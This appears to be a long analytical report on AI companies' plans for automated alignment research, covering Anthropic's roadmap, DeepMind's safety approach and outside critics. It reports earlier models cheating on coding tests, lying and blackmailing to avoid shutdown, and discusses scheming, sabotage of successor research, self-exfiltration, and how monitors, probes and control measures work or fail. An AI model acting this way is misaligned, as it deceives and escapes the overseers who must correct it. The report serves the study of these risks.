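On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several safety measures, including a delay to the company's next model, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January 2027, partly to improve alignment, and will wait longer if it finds the improvements insufficient. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay shows that Anthropic will give up development time for safety. But Anthropic set no alignment goal with a test, so outsiders must rely on its judgment in January of whether the improvements are sufficient.

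For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. During that time, it may use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Safety research, including automated alignment research, would then have a head start of up to two weeks with each model. That is long enough for several of the 48-hour runs that Chen and colleagues gave their agents, but it leaves people little time to check what the agents found. Anthropic is still testing the rule, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

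Anthropic set two new policy goals in October, and both were still open on November 24. One is a proposal, due December 15, 2026, on how governments can support embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the access of an employee. It should cover who pays them and how they stay independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR will publish its assessments. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the idea but thinks AI companies are giving evaluators less than full employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property.

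The other goal, due January 15, 2027, is a framework for governing the pace of AI development. Anthropic's stated reason is that automated research could make progress too fast for safety measures to keep up. It promised to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it had decided against one, and either would meet the goal.

Amodei's essay covers both subjects. His five principles for legislation include embedded evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. He calls them "an early outline", which suggests that the promised documents are still to come. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has met a goal, and in July it decided that its Advanced AI Framework, published the month before, fulfilled its earlier policy goal. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts,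 reports that Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill and shared it with members of Congress.

### Bowman's checklist

The roadmap leaves out how Anthropic would use AI researchers to solve alignment, but senior members of its alignment staff have written about this as individuals. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, described what the company would need to achieve. He stressed that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few points.

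Bowman divided the work into stages by AI capability. His only date was a guess that AI able to replace people in all remote-work jobs would probably arrive this decade. Until then, he wrote, Anthropic should stay close to the frontier and learn to align its models well enough to "get a lot of useful work" out of them. He thought the company could tolerate some risk of misalignment at this stage, because it would not yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehavior before it became a global catastrophe.

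The next stage, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when AI can replace human researchers but is not yet far better than they are. People would then rely largely on automated researchers to find ways of aligning much more capable systems, while keeping enough understanding to judge the results. Before the stage ended, they would have to either solve the core problems completely or make AI reliably accept human correction. Bowman lists no tasks for the stage after that, when AI is broadly superhuman, because he hopes none will remain.

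Bowman warned that the homework stage might end abruptly if AI research began to accelerate itself. Anthropic therefore needs a plan for this stage most, but its roadmap contains almost nothing about it. The roadmap's goals include several items from Bowman's preparation stage, such as automated red-teaming and tests on deliberately misaligned models, but not finding methods to align much more capable AI. Bowman also counted on Anthropic being able to pause if its safeguards fell short, under a rule the company has since narrowed.

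One of his ideas is a good test of the roadmap. He imagines another company adopting Anthropic's policy and putting it in the hands of someone who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the company will still behave safely, or at least fail visibly. A skeptic in charge of the roadmap could retire every alignment goal as long as they logged each change, so the public would see the failure but the roadmap wouldn't prevent it.

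A reader of Bowman's post thought it lacked a clear exit plan, because Bowman seemed to leave the hardest decisions to governments once AI was broadly superhuman. The reader also argued that a company needs protection against the most capable states as soon as its AI speeds up capabilities research more than fivefold. Bowman called for that level of security at a later stage, and expected it to require measures such as the isolated networks that Anthropic's staff doubted in May 2026.

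### Leike's case for an automated researcher

Jan Leike, who helped write OpenAI's 2022 plan and now works at Anthropic, was more optimistic in January 2026, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Early in 2025 he had been worried enough about alignment to write an internal memo, because models trained largely by trial and reward were cheating on programming tests and lying, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

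By the end of that year he had changed his mind, mainly because of automated auditing. An auditing agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. A separate AI system then grades the conversation. On this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Leike credits simple changes to training. After Anthropic added some training data and prompts aimed at harmful actions that models take on their own initiative, such as blackmail, this behavior fell to nearly zero and stayed there. His team also looked inside the models to estimate how much of the improvement came from models recognizing a test and behaving well for it, and concluded that the effect was small.

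Leike accepts that this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what today's models produce. But he thinks people only need to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and aligned well enough for them to trust its research more than their own. They can check such a model because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, a model at their level could too, and it would then do that work for them.

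He believes this researcher is close. Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code and ran standard experiments and audits mostly by itself. Since Sonnet 3.7, Claude models had also passed the interview in which the alignment team asks job candidates to brainstorm research ideas. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Ten months later, OpenAI's staff gave a median answer of 40%, but their question covered only coding agents.

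Leike's argument is strongest where researchers can score the results. His examples include automated auditing of released models and automated red-teaming of their safeguards. Anthropic could write dated goals for these now, as it did for red-teaming its classifiers. Leike is less sure about "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, such as deciding which research questions matter. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise AI on hard tasks of this kind and made little progress. Leike suggests a workaround in which models try many ideas, keep the interesting results and repeat them to check that they hold.

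Repeating an experiment catches accidental errors but not a mistaken assumption shared by every copy of the model, which a commenter on the essay thinks is the more serious danger. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other, while a field that depends on one model, or a few similar ones, could make the same mistake everywhere. The commenter adds that research involves fuzzy judgments throughout, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention, so people cannot check them all separately. If that is right, people could read everything an automated researcher writes and still miss its errors, and Leike's argument relies on people being able to check its work.

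Not everyone at Anthropic shares this optimism. Another essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, was adapted from an internal company document. It also describes most current models as fairly well aligned, so the two essays differ mainly about what comes next. Outside the company, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks that the existential risk from misaligned AI depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce it to 7%. Leike agrees that the work is unfinished, and warns that AI has begun to automate AI research and that people might not have much time to learn how to align a superintelligence.

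## Google DeepMind: planning a few years ahead, without dates for automated alignment

Google DeepMind also expects AI to do most of its safety research eventually. But the documents that best explain its approach set no target date like OpenAI's for an automated researcher, and no dated alignment goal like the one Anthropic retired. The company's scientists have argued that such detailed plans would be premature.

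Google DeepMind set out most of its reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google (2025) presented as "a starting point for vital conversations with the wider industry". The paper plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) described how the work of the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team had changed since August 2024. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at the company, also defended the approach in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded before February 2026. Shah stressed that the opinions were his alone, so the interview is weaker evidence of the company's plans than the paper, but it contains his most direct argument that developers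 need to prepare very little for automated alignment research.

### Why Google DeepMind expects few surprises

The 2025 paper makes five assumptions about how AI will develop. Today's methods, which train models with ever more data and compute, will stay dominant. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, though 2030 is plausible. AI may speed up its own development. General capabilities will rise with compute, data and research effort, without large sudden jumps, which the paper calls "approximate continuity".

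Progress that is smooth relative to compute and labor may still be very uneven in calendar time. For example, if every doubling of research effort improves a company's models by about the same amount, and effort doubles every year, the models improve at a steady yearly pace. If AI agents then take over the research and effort doubles every month, the models improve about as much each month as they used to in a year.

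The paper uses a simple growth model to ask whether this could happen. If A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into improving it, then

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips c, then I = cA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this gives

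dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β+1)

Growth keeps accelerating if λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. For computer chess, which has the best data, the paper cites an estimate of 0.83 by Erdil and colleagues. At that value, doubling the effort makes software only about 1.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run about 1.8 times as many AI researchers, and each round of improvement is smaller than the last. In the other fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes its growth estimates too high, and growth in the number of chips, which makes them too low. The paper concludes only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for.

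Its evidence for continuity is stronger. Large jumps have been rare in the history of technology, and scores on broad AI tests follow compute fairly predictably, although one study the paper cites had forecast errors of up to 20 percentage points when compute rose tenfold. Models have sometimes improved suddenly on single tasks, but the paper's researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. In the two they describe, developers had increased training compute about tenfold or more. They argue that smaller surprises are acceptable if they are infrequent and confined to narrow skills. They also warn that someone outside the company could find a cheap way to make an already released model much more capable before anyone has tested the improved version for safety.

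Google DeepMind already relies on continuity when it releases models. Shah told Wiblin that the company sets the alarm level in its tests for dangerous capabilities well below the point of real danger. He thinks that if a model scored under that level a month ago, the company can release a slightly newer one without repeating the test first.

He does not extend this reasoning to a model's behavior. He said small changes late in training can make one model much more "evil" than the last, so developers need to test for that before release if their safety argument depends on it. A misaligned model might also behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed at something worse. Safety methods would then have to keep working beyond the point where anyone had been able to test them. Continuity therefore gives developers better warning of dangerous abilities than of misalignment.

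A critical review, *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, strongly agreed with the three assumptions that precede continuity but called continuity "scary as all hell". The concern is reasonable because, according to Google DeepMind's paper, if AI went in a single step from chatbots to replacing all human work, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. Google DeepMind's approach would help little in that case, because it depends on seeing problems early enough to work on them.

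### Three months to five years

If developers will see problems coming, they do not have to solve them all now. The paper proposes working on risks that could follow from foreseeable improvements in AI and deferring more speculative ones until there is better evidence. Shah says his team roughly forecasts which problems could matter over the next few months or years and asks whether it is ready for them. If it is not, the company might slow down, pause, or talk to governments.

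How far ahead they plan depends on the topic, but Shah puts the range at three months to five years. "The goal isn't 'Know how to align ASI [artificial superintelligence], or else do nothing,'" he said. He thinks it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem that superintelligence will raise, let alone to have solved them.

Shah gave anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist as particular observers, as an example of a problem he would leave for later. Normally, two perfect reasoners with the same evidence should agree. In anthropics they may rightly disagree because they are different observers, so even a perfectly aligned AI system could reach different conclusions from a person. Developers may one day have to decide whether to let AI do such research for them, but Shah sees no reason to decide now.

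Wiblin suggested that this meant planning for the next model or two and hoping that later problems would solve themselves. Shah replied that five years covers many models. He estimated that for about another four years developers would be able to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and said that his team was already working on what to do afterwards. One idea is to treat an AI agent as a possibly hostile employee, giving it its own identity and few permissions, and requiring it to justify in writing each further permission it requests.

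If AI made research ten times faster, five years of progress at today's pace would take six months, and a safety team still working at its old speed would have six months to do five years of work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that AI must therefore speed up safety work as well. The paper predicts that in the foreseeable future AI will help with particular jobs, such as running experiments, creating datasets and building the models that score other models' answers. People would then delegate harder work, until AI did "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety".

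In a fast takeoff, Google DeepMind's plan depends on automated alignment research, although that research is not the company's primary aim. Without such research, researchers could not count on having time to deal with each problem as it appeared, even if progress stayed smooth relative to compute and labor.

The plan also depends on automation beyond human level. The paper leaves the particular risks of superintelligence to future work but describes how developers might get there through what it calls bootstrapping, in which AI systems that people have already aligned would design the next ones and align them better than people could. This works only if the earlier system is aligned. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned system from causing severe harm, but they could not make it "try its best" to align its successor. It might sabotage the research, and people might not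 notice, because novel research can be hard to verify.

### Shah's argument for preparing later

Wiblin said he heard very little about automated alignment research from Google DeepMind, although OpenAI had once talked about it all the time and Anthropic also discussed it. Responding to the worry that alignment research will fall behind, Shah agreed that he saw little need to prepare.

1. AI will speed up capabilities research by supplying labor for it, and a company can apply the same labor to alignment.
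2. Alignment research can make progress by ordinary means. Researchers look at what goes wrong with current models, forecast a little about the next few, perhaps a year ahead, and fix the problems with fairly normal machine learning research.
3. Research of this kind looks very much like capabilities research.
4. The two still differ considerably today, but the differences will be relatively small by the time AI can do automated research.
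5. So an AI system that greatly speeds up capabilities research should do the same for alignment research, as long as the company is willing to spend compute on it.
6. Nobody knows yet what automated research will look like, so researchers will achieve more by working on other problems now and adapting when such systems arrive.

Shah's argument depends heavily on the second step, and his own worries cast some doubt on it. He told Wiblin that he first became concerned about misalignment because people might be unable to follow the arguments of superhuman models or understand how they think. He said current models do not yet pose that problem, so success in aligning them is not much evidence about the future. If solving it takes new ideas, alignment research may look less like ordinary machine learning just as AI becomes able to do it. Shah could reply that the first automated researchers will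 only have to align models slightly more capable than themselves. That is a reasonable answer if progress is continuous, but it means that any doubts about continuity also apply to his argument.

The third and fourth steps are also open to dispute. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research lacks the quick feedback that capabilities researchers get. The forecast in the 2025 paper was also more cautious than Shah's. It expected AI to speed up both kinds of research at roughly similar rates in the foreseeable future, but the paper described the longer term as hard to predict. The paper said the company might need to invest more in applying AI to safety if capabilities research gained much more, but left how to do this to future work.

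The fifth step depends on a condition the company controls. Even if AI agents were equally good at alignment and capabilities research, alignment could fall behind if a company assigned nearly all of them to capabilities. Shah's argument shows at most that a company could keep alignment research on pace with capabilities, and he did not say what share of compute that would take.

The sixth step, a claim about priorities, is somewhat persuasive. Shah says that a company can make only a few safety improvements to its models at a time, because each change can disturb something else, such as speed or how well a model follows instructions. Preparing for an unknown system leaves staff less time for those improvements. But some preparation does not depend on what the system looks like. A company could decide now how it would divide its compute, or collect alignment problems with known answers for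 testing an automated researcher.

Waiting also does less harm if there is plenty of time. Shah thought it might take a decade to build AI systems barely on par with human AI researchers. He expected the first ones to be slow and perhaps more expensive than people, so the acceleration would then take years rather than months. He thought an AI system that only writes code extremely well would not be enough. He compared it to the microscope, which helps scientists work faster but does not come up with ideas. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is far earlier than Shah's estimate. If OpenAI meets it, Google DeepMind will have much less time to adapt than he assumed.

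Shah's team worked with Epoch AI on a way to detect acceleration, developing the method behind Epoch's index of AI capabilities. If AI began to speed up its own development, he expects the index would rise faster. Developers could take this as a sign that they had waited long enough, though the index can only show acceleration that has already produced better models.

Shah is more worried about governance. Making AI policy requires different skills from machine learning, so a system that greatly speeds up research may help regulators less. Governments may also be unwilling to use it. He said that he did not know the solution, and that speeding up governance would be one of his top two choices if he had to change careers. He wants people to start preparing for this problem now.

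### The July 2026 turn to current Gemini models

Shah's team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, the company's main AI model, because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The researchers concentrated instead on more conceptual methods that they thought could scale to superintelligence. By July 2026 this had changed. Shah and Farquhar wrote, "We are now fully in the midgame," and said that the team was focusing more on getting its methods into production.

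The clearest example is Deep Alignment, a fairly new area of work. Its researchers look for projects that are likely to carry over to future AI systems, then work with the Gemini teams to use the results in real models. One study examined how different stages of training after pretraining affect Gemini's safety. Another examined why simple filters on the training data often fail to produce the safety properties researchers want. In a third, researchers trained models on synthetic documents to instill good principles.

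Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. First, today's models are probably similar enough to the future systems that will substantially accelerate AI research that progress on today's models has a good chance of transferring. Second, choices made now may shape later models. For example, people can still read models' written reasoning partly because of how developers train them. Third, the team wants to be ready for short timelines, in which near-future Gemini models directly drive recursive AI research and therefore need to be aligned themselves.

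This reasoning fits the idea of bootstrapping, because an AI system has to be well aligned before anyone can rely on it to align the next one. In practice, the team is helping to prepare AI systems that could do alignment research, even if it is not preparing the research itself. But Shah and Farquhar do not present Deep Alignment as a plan for automated alignment research, and they prepare for short timelines as a possibility without forecasting them. They argue that alignment work will transfer from current models to future ones, which their team doubted until recently, but they do not offer a test of this claim.

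The team has already automated some safety work. It built agents that compare two versions of a model and quickly show researchers how a technique has changed the model's behavior, and several Deep Alignment projects have used them. It also built Gram, which automatically tests models for a tendency to sabotage and looks for the cause when one misbehaves. These tools resemble the automated auditing that made Anthropic's Leike optimistic, but Shah and Farquhar do not say how much of the team's work the tools now do.

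### No dates, budget or success criterion

The July 2026 summary gives no date by which AI should do any part of the team's alignment research. It includes no figures for the staff or compute the company will devote to automating that research, and no criterion for judging whether the automation has worked. Such a criterion would be hard to write, since the team finds that alignment tests are usually either important or feasible but not both. Shah's interview contains no such figures or criteria either. He opposes firm safety commitments in general because researchers keep changing their minds about what works.

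*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions 2030 as a plausible date for powerful AI, not as a target for safety work. In discussing its limitations, the paper says a stronger approach would cover the possibility that automated researchers develop future safety measures.

Leaving out a date is consistent with Shah's argument, since he thinks nobody can know when the necessary systems will arrive. His argument explains the lack of a resource commitment less well. It depends on the company being willing to devote compute to alignment when the time comes, and publishing a minimum share would give outsiders a reason to believe it will be.

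The plan is to slow down or pause when the team is unprepared, but Shah did not say what would count as unprepared. His team can recommend against releasing a model, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it.

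## The critics: no developer has a concrete plan for short timelines

Google DeepMind would rather adapt to automated researchers when they arrive than plan for them now. Since 2022, outside critics have asked Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for more definite plans. Most accept that AI will do a large part of alignment research, but they want to know what a company would do, step by step, if AI able to replace its best researchers arrived within two or three years.

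### The challenge of December 2022

In his December 2022 write-up of the challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind, Rob Bensinger reported Eliezer Yudkowsky's impression that neither company had any plan, even a secret one.

Bensinger mainly argued that writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice conflicts. For example, a safety team might assume that it will have three months to test each new model, while the product team assumes a release every six weeks. A company with a written plan can also trace which decisions depended on an assumption when new evidence overturns it. And if several companies published plans, they would in some sense compete to have the sanest one.

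His requirements were fairly modest. A plan could branch wherever the company was unsure, and it could be vague about details that would reveal how to build more capable AI. But a plan to build AGI first and be conscientious about safety afterwards would not have met the challenge.

Bensinger had not shown the companies a draft, and he offered to amend the post if their staff proved it wrong. One reader would have been very surprised if either company had done very little strategic thinking, but less surprised if it had no agreed view or no clear document setting one out.

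Google DeepMind's 2025 paper and Anthropic's roadmap have since filled part of this gap, but neither describes how the company would hand alignment research over to AI.

### A company that will wait only three months

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn asked AI companies for plans detailed enough for governments, academics and the public to criticize and improve. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, but he wrote the post in a personal capacity and called it "low-effort". He considered Bowman's checklist and a similar list by Karnofsky insufficient given the stakes, though he granted that neither man had meant his list as a full plan.

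He imagined an AI company telling him that it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out any plan he gave it that delayed the company by no more than three months. He wanted to be able to give that company the best possible plan, and he thought this was urgent because of his median forecast.

| Year | What Hobbhahn expected AI to do |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Complete machine learning engineering tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, fairly reliably |
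| 2025 | Complete tasks of two to four hours reliably, and sometimes do modest research |
| 2026 | Complete eight-hour tasks reliably, and sometimes do research that a top conference would accept |
| 2027 | Replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability |
| 2028 | Work as 10,000 to 1 million automated researchers at AI companies |
| 2029 | Be able to do more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024, including physical ones |
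| 2030 | Work in every part of society, as billions of systems with superhuman general abilities |

He gave three reasons. AI had improved faster than most people expected since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The companies forecast similar dates, as did several former employees who had less reason to exaggerate. He also saw no fundamental obstacle left. He had once seen about a 30% chance of one, because models might not benefit from more computing power while working on an answer, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 models convinced him otherwise. He accepted that a hardware shortage might slow everything down. But he asked readers only to give his timeline a chance of more than 10%, which he thought was enough to require a plan.

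### The forecast in late 2026

By OpenAI's figures, its agents still completed fewer than half of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, so on these tasks AI has not yet reached the level Hobbhahn forecast for 2025. He did not say whether his forecast referred to well-defined tests, on which agents usually do better, or to a company's everyday work.

He was closer to right about research itself, where he expected only occasional successes. Chen and colleagues' agents found useful alignment methods, although people had chosen the problems and the tests. AI models seem to be further behind at judging which research is worth doing. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) that Anthropic has a test of taste in AI safety research on which scores fall over time, to below chance, once a shortcut is removed. He added that the models might disagree with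 the philosophy of research behind the test.

Hobbhahn also allowed that AI might replace a top researcher as early as the end of 2025 or in 2026. That did not happen in 2025, and OpenAI's figures make 2026 look very unlikely. His median date of 2027 is still possible. Anthropic calls early 2027 plausible for similar abilities, and OpenAI's target is March 2028. Mowshowitz wrote that if trends continued and nobody slowed down, superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. A delay of a year or two would give companies more time to prepare, but Hobbhahn's question would still apply.

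### Two minimum conditions

Hobbhahn named two minimum requirements for companies. The first is to secure a model's weights, the numbers from training that anyone needs to run the model. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, he wanted security at level four or higher on the five-level scale of RAND, a research organization. Level four should stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Without it, someone could steal the model, or the model could copy itself out of the company, and nobody could be sure that the copy was running under the company's safety measures. He also wanted companies to stop intruders from retraining models inside the company and to protect the research secrets that would let rivals build their own.

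Strong security takes years to arrange. One commenter on the post inferred from Google's own safety framework that its security was then below level three. Another, who had worked at Google, thought the company's security was much better in practice than that reading suggested. Hobbhahn doubted that any company could reach level five within two or three years, and warned that a company would have to start on some of the protections long before it needed them.

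The second condition is that the first AI system to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, "isn't successfully scheming". A scheming model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goal. The condition still holds if a model tries to scheme, as long as people detect it or prevent the scheme from working. Hobbhahn hoped that people would use a system that met this condition to do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and use the results to align its successor. A scheming system could corrupt that research from the start. OpenAI had conceded a similar danger in 2022, and Hobbhahn tried to say what a company should do about it.

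### Two layers of measures

His first layer contains the measures he considered indispensable. The main defense depends on whether people can read a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning shows why the model acts as it does. As long as both are true, Hobbhahn would monitor the reasoning and the actions in great detail. A small, fast model could read everything a larger one writes and flag signs that the larger model is hiding a goal or trying to gain access it does not need. Developers could also train probes, simple formulas that turn a network's internal activity into a score for one kind of bad behavior. A probe takes so little compute that a company could run thousands at once.

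If people can no longer read the model's reasoning, the main defense becomes control, a method developed by the nonprofit Redwood Research. Developers assume that the model is scheming and set up its work so that the model can be useful but can't do serious harm. Reading the reasoning and control each serve as the backup when the other is the main defense.

Hobbhahn wanted companies to keep models' reasoning readable, even at perhaps double the cost for ordinary uses and up to five times the cost when the stakes are high. If a company's models began reasoning in ways people could not follow, he wanted it to tell everyone as soon as possible, because other developers and governments would need to change their priorities. Pachocki did something close to this in 2026, when he wrote that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. Under Hobbhahn's plan, the main defense should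 then start to shift toward control.

The first layer also includes better tests, stronger security and more such research on scheming. Hobbhahn suggested searching 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming. He also wanted companies to decide in advance when they would ignore such signs, retrain the model or throw it away.

The second layer, which is important but has lower priority, includes better training methods and continued work on interpretability and scalable oversight (ways for people, often with AI's help, to judge work they could not judge alone). Hobbhahn did not expect either field to be ready in time for a company to depend on it. He suggested that human researchers might do better to write 100 project proposals for AI systems to carry out later, though he had not thought this through. Even a company that followed Shah in preparing little could do this now.

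In the rest of the second layer, the company's leaders should agree on what evidence would make them pause, and look for it. They should also explain the plan to their staff, to outside experts under confidentiality agreements, and to the public.

### What Hobbhahn's plan lacks

Hobbhahn called his plan a "throw the kitchen sink at the problem" approach and listed its faults. It does not state its assumptions about the source and size of the risk. It also does not specify how much a company would spend on safety or how much risk it would still accept, so nobody can say which measures are worth their cost or when a company has done enough.

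He also combined defenses without showing that they fail independently. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of a model's attempts to deceive. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only about 1%, but if they fail on the same attempts, the second monitor adds nothing. He wanted experiments to test whether monitors that read a model's text fail on the same attempts as probes that read its internal activity.

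Finally, the plan is inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay twice as much for readable reasoning. Each part would also need far more detail, and he thought every section could be a 50-page report.

One commenter liked the plan but objected to the claim that a company must do everything in the first layer to avoid a probable catastrophe. The commenter thought readable reasoning and good monitoring alone would very likely stop the first research-accelerating AI from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said a more accurate claim would be that skipping these measures carries more risk than he, and in his view humanity, should accept. This makes the missing budget a more serious fault, because whether a measure is necessary now depends on a level of risk he never stated.

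Another commenter thought he had said too little about how to align a model, since control works only until it fails. The commenter also wanted a plan for when someone else steals or reproduces the first aligned system.

### Cotra on the share of AI labor

In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024, observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to rely more on AI in their safety plans as it improves. She asked what people should do if they learned that AI had almost fully automated research at a leading company. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten to thirty years might then take six months to two years. AI might not be very dangerous at the start of that period, but it could be by the end.

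Cotra would use the time to move as much AI labor as possible from making AI more capable to protecting people from the next generations of it. Whether this would work depends on how much labor a company moves. A company whose AI agents do as much research as 10,000 people could truthfully say that it uses AI to make AI safe if it assigned half of them to safety. It could say the same if it assigned 2%, which would put the equivalent of 200 researchers on safety and 9,800 on more capable models.

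None of the plans described so far gives this share. Anthropic's 14-day rule comes closest, and would cover about 8% of the time if a new model remained the company's best for six months. Older models could continue capabilities research during those 14 days, and Anthropic does not promise to use the new model for safety work.

Cotra also explained that a leading company might not volunteer a large share of its AI labor for safety because it could lose its lead if it did so alone. She hoped that a clear warning 6 to 18 months before radical superintelligence would give companies a chance to act together. The risk of losing its lead is a good reason for a company not to promise a large share unconditionally, but it could still publish the share it would move if its rivals did the same.

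She considered it crucial to work out how far people can trust the AI's output. Checking everything slows the research, but if people stop checking, they may give AI the power to take over.

### Grades from outside reviewers

In July 2026, seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that all three companies answered. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the areas closest to their expertise, judging companies against fixed standards rather than each other. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

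| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry, and the other six companies all received an F for it. (The institute's summary gives C- as the highest grade in this area, but its table shows nothing above D+.) The area has four indicators: whether a company has published a credible and detailed strategy for extreme risks, how it monitors and controls its models internally, what safety research it publishes, and how it supports outside researchers.

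The institute reported that reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which scored higher than the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. So a grade for strategy alone would probably have been lower than D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". David Krueger, a reviewer who teaches at the University of Montreal, called the lack of progress toward credible plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades.

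These grades are limited evidence about plans for automated alignment research. The reviewers graded extreme risks as a whole, and no indicator covers automation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers agreed. It also says it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor strategy. Its June cutoff came before OpenAI's reports of September and November, Google DeepMind's July summary and Anthropic's new rule.

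The index's grades have changed little. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D for existential risk in the previous edition, published in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since gained a fraction of a grade, but the panel also gained a member, so the higher grades may not reflect real improvement.

### Are the plans secret?

Companies might have better plans than they publish. Bensinger accepted that publishing a plan could reveal how to build more capable AI, and Hobbhahn asked only for plans "minus secret information". Cotra described commercial pressure against disclosure, since a company that reveals it is quickly gaining research insights invites rivals to copy it, and one that reveals slow progress may lose investors. Companies also find it embarrassing to report that a model lied and covered its tracks.

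Secrecy is a good explanation for missing technical detail. It doesn't explain as well why the plans leave out a share of AI labor, a condition for pausing or a date for handing work over, since none of these would teach a rival how to train a model. Anthropic already publishes a redacted version of its roadmap, and OpenAI has published its agents' success rates, which are close to the internal data that Cotra expected companies to resist sharing. A secret plan also loses the benefit Hobbhahn had in mind, which is that outsiders can find its mistakes.

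Shah's objection that detailed plans go stale is a separate matter, though Bensinger had partly allowed for it by accepting plans that branch.

### What governments might do

In the most substantial reply to Hobbhahn, a commenter pointed out that he leaves the problem mostly to the companies. In Hobbhahn's default scenario, the United States does help guard the leading project, and some voluntary commitments may become law, but he expects no major treaty and no large new legislation in the United States or Britain.

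The commenter thought this assumption reasonable but far from certain, since governments sometimes change course suddenly, as the United States did after September 11, 2001. A plan built around governments would involve different work: demonstrating dangerous capabilities to senior officials, preparing proposals for an international project, developing ways to verify that countries were keeping an agreement, and working out what the trailing companies should do if one company gained a lead that nobody could close. Another commenter doubted that the race could end well without governments.

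Events in 2026 partly support the commenter. In June, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. So a government can act quickly against a model. But an order about a public release does not stop a company from using the model internally, where automated research takes place.

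The companies have also begun to call on governments to help them slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each of them would stop only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. When it published the index in July, none of them had said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

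## Which alignment tasks the developers expect AI to do

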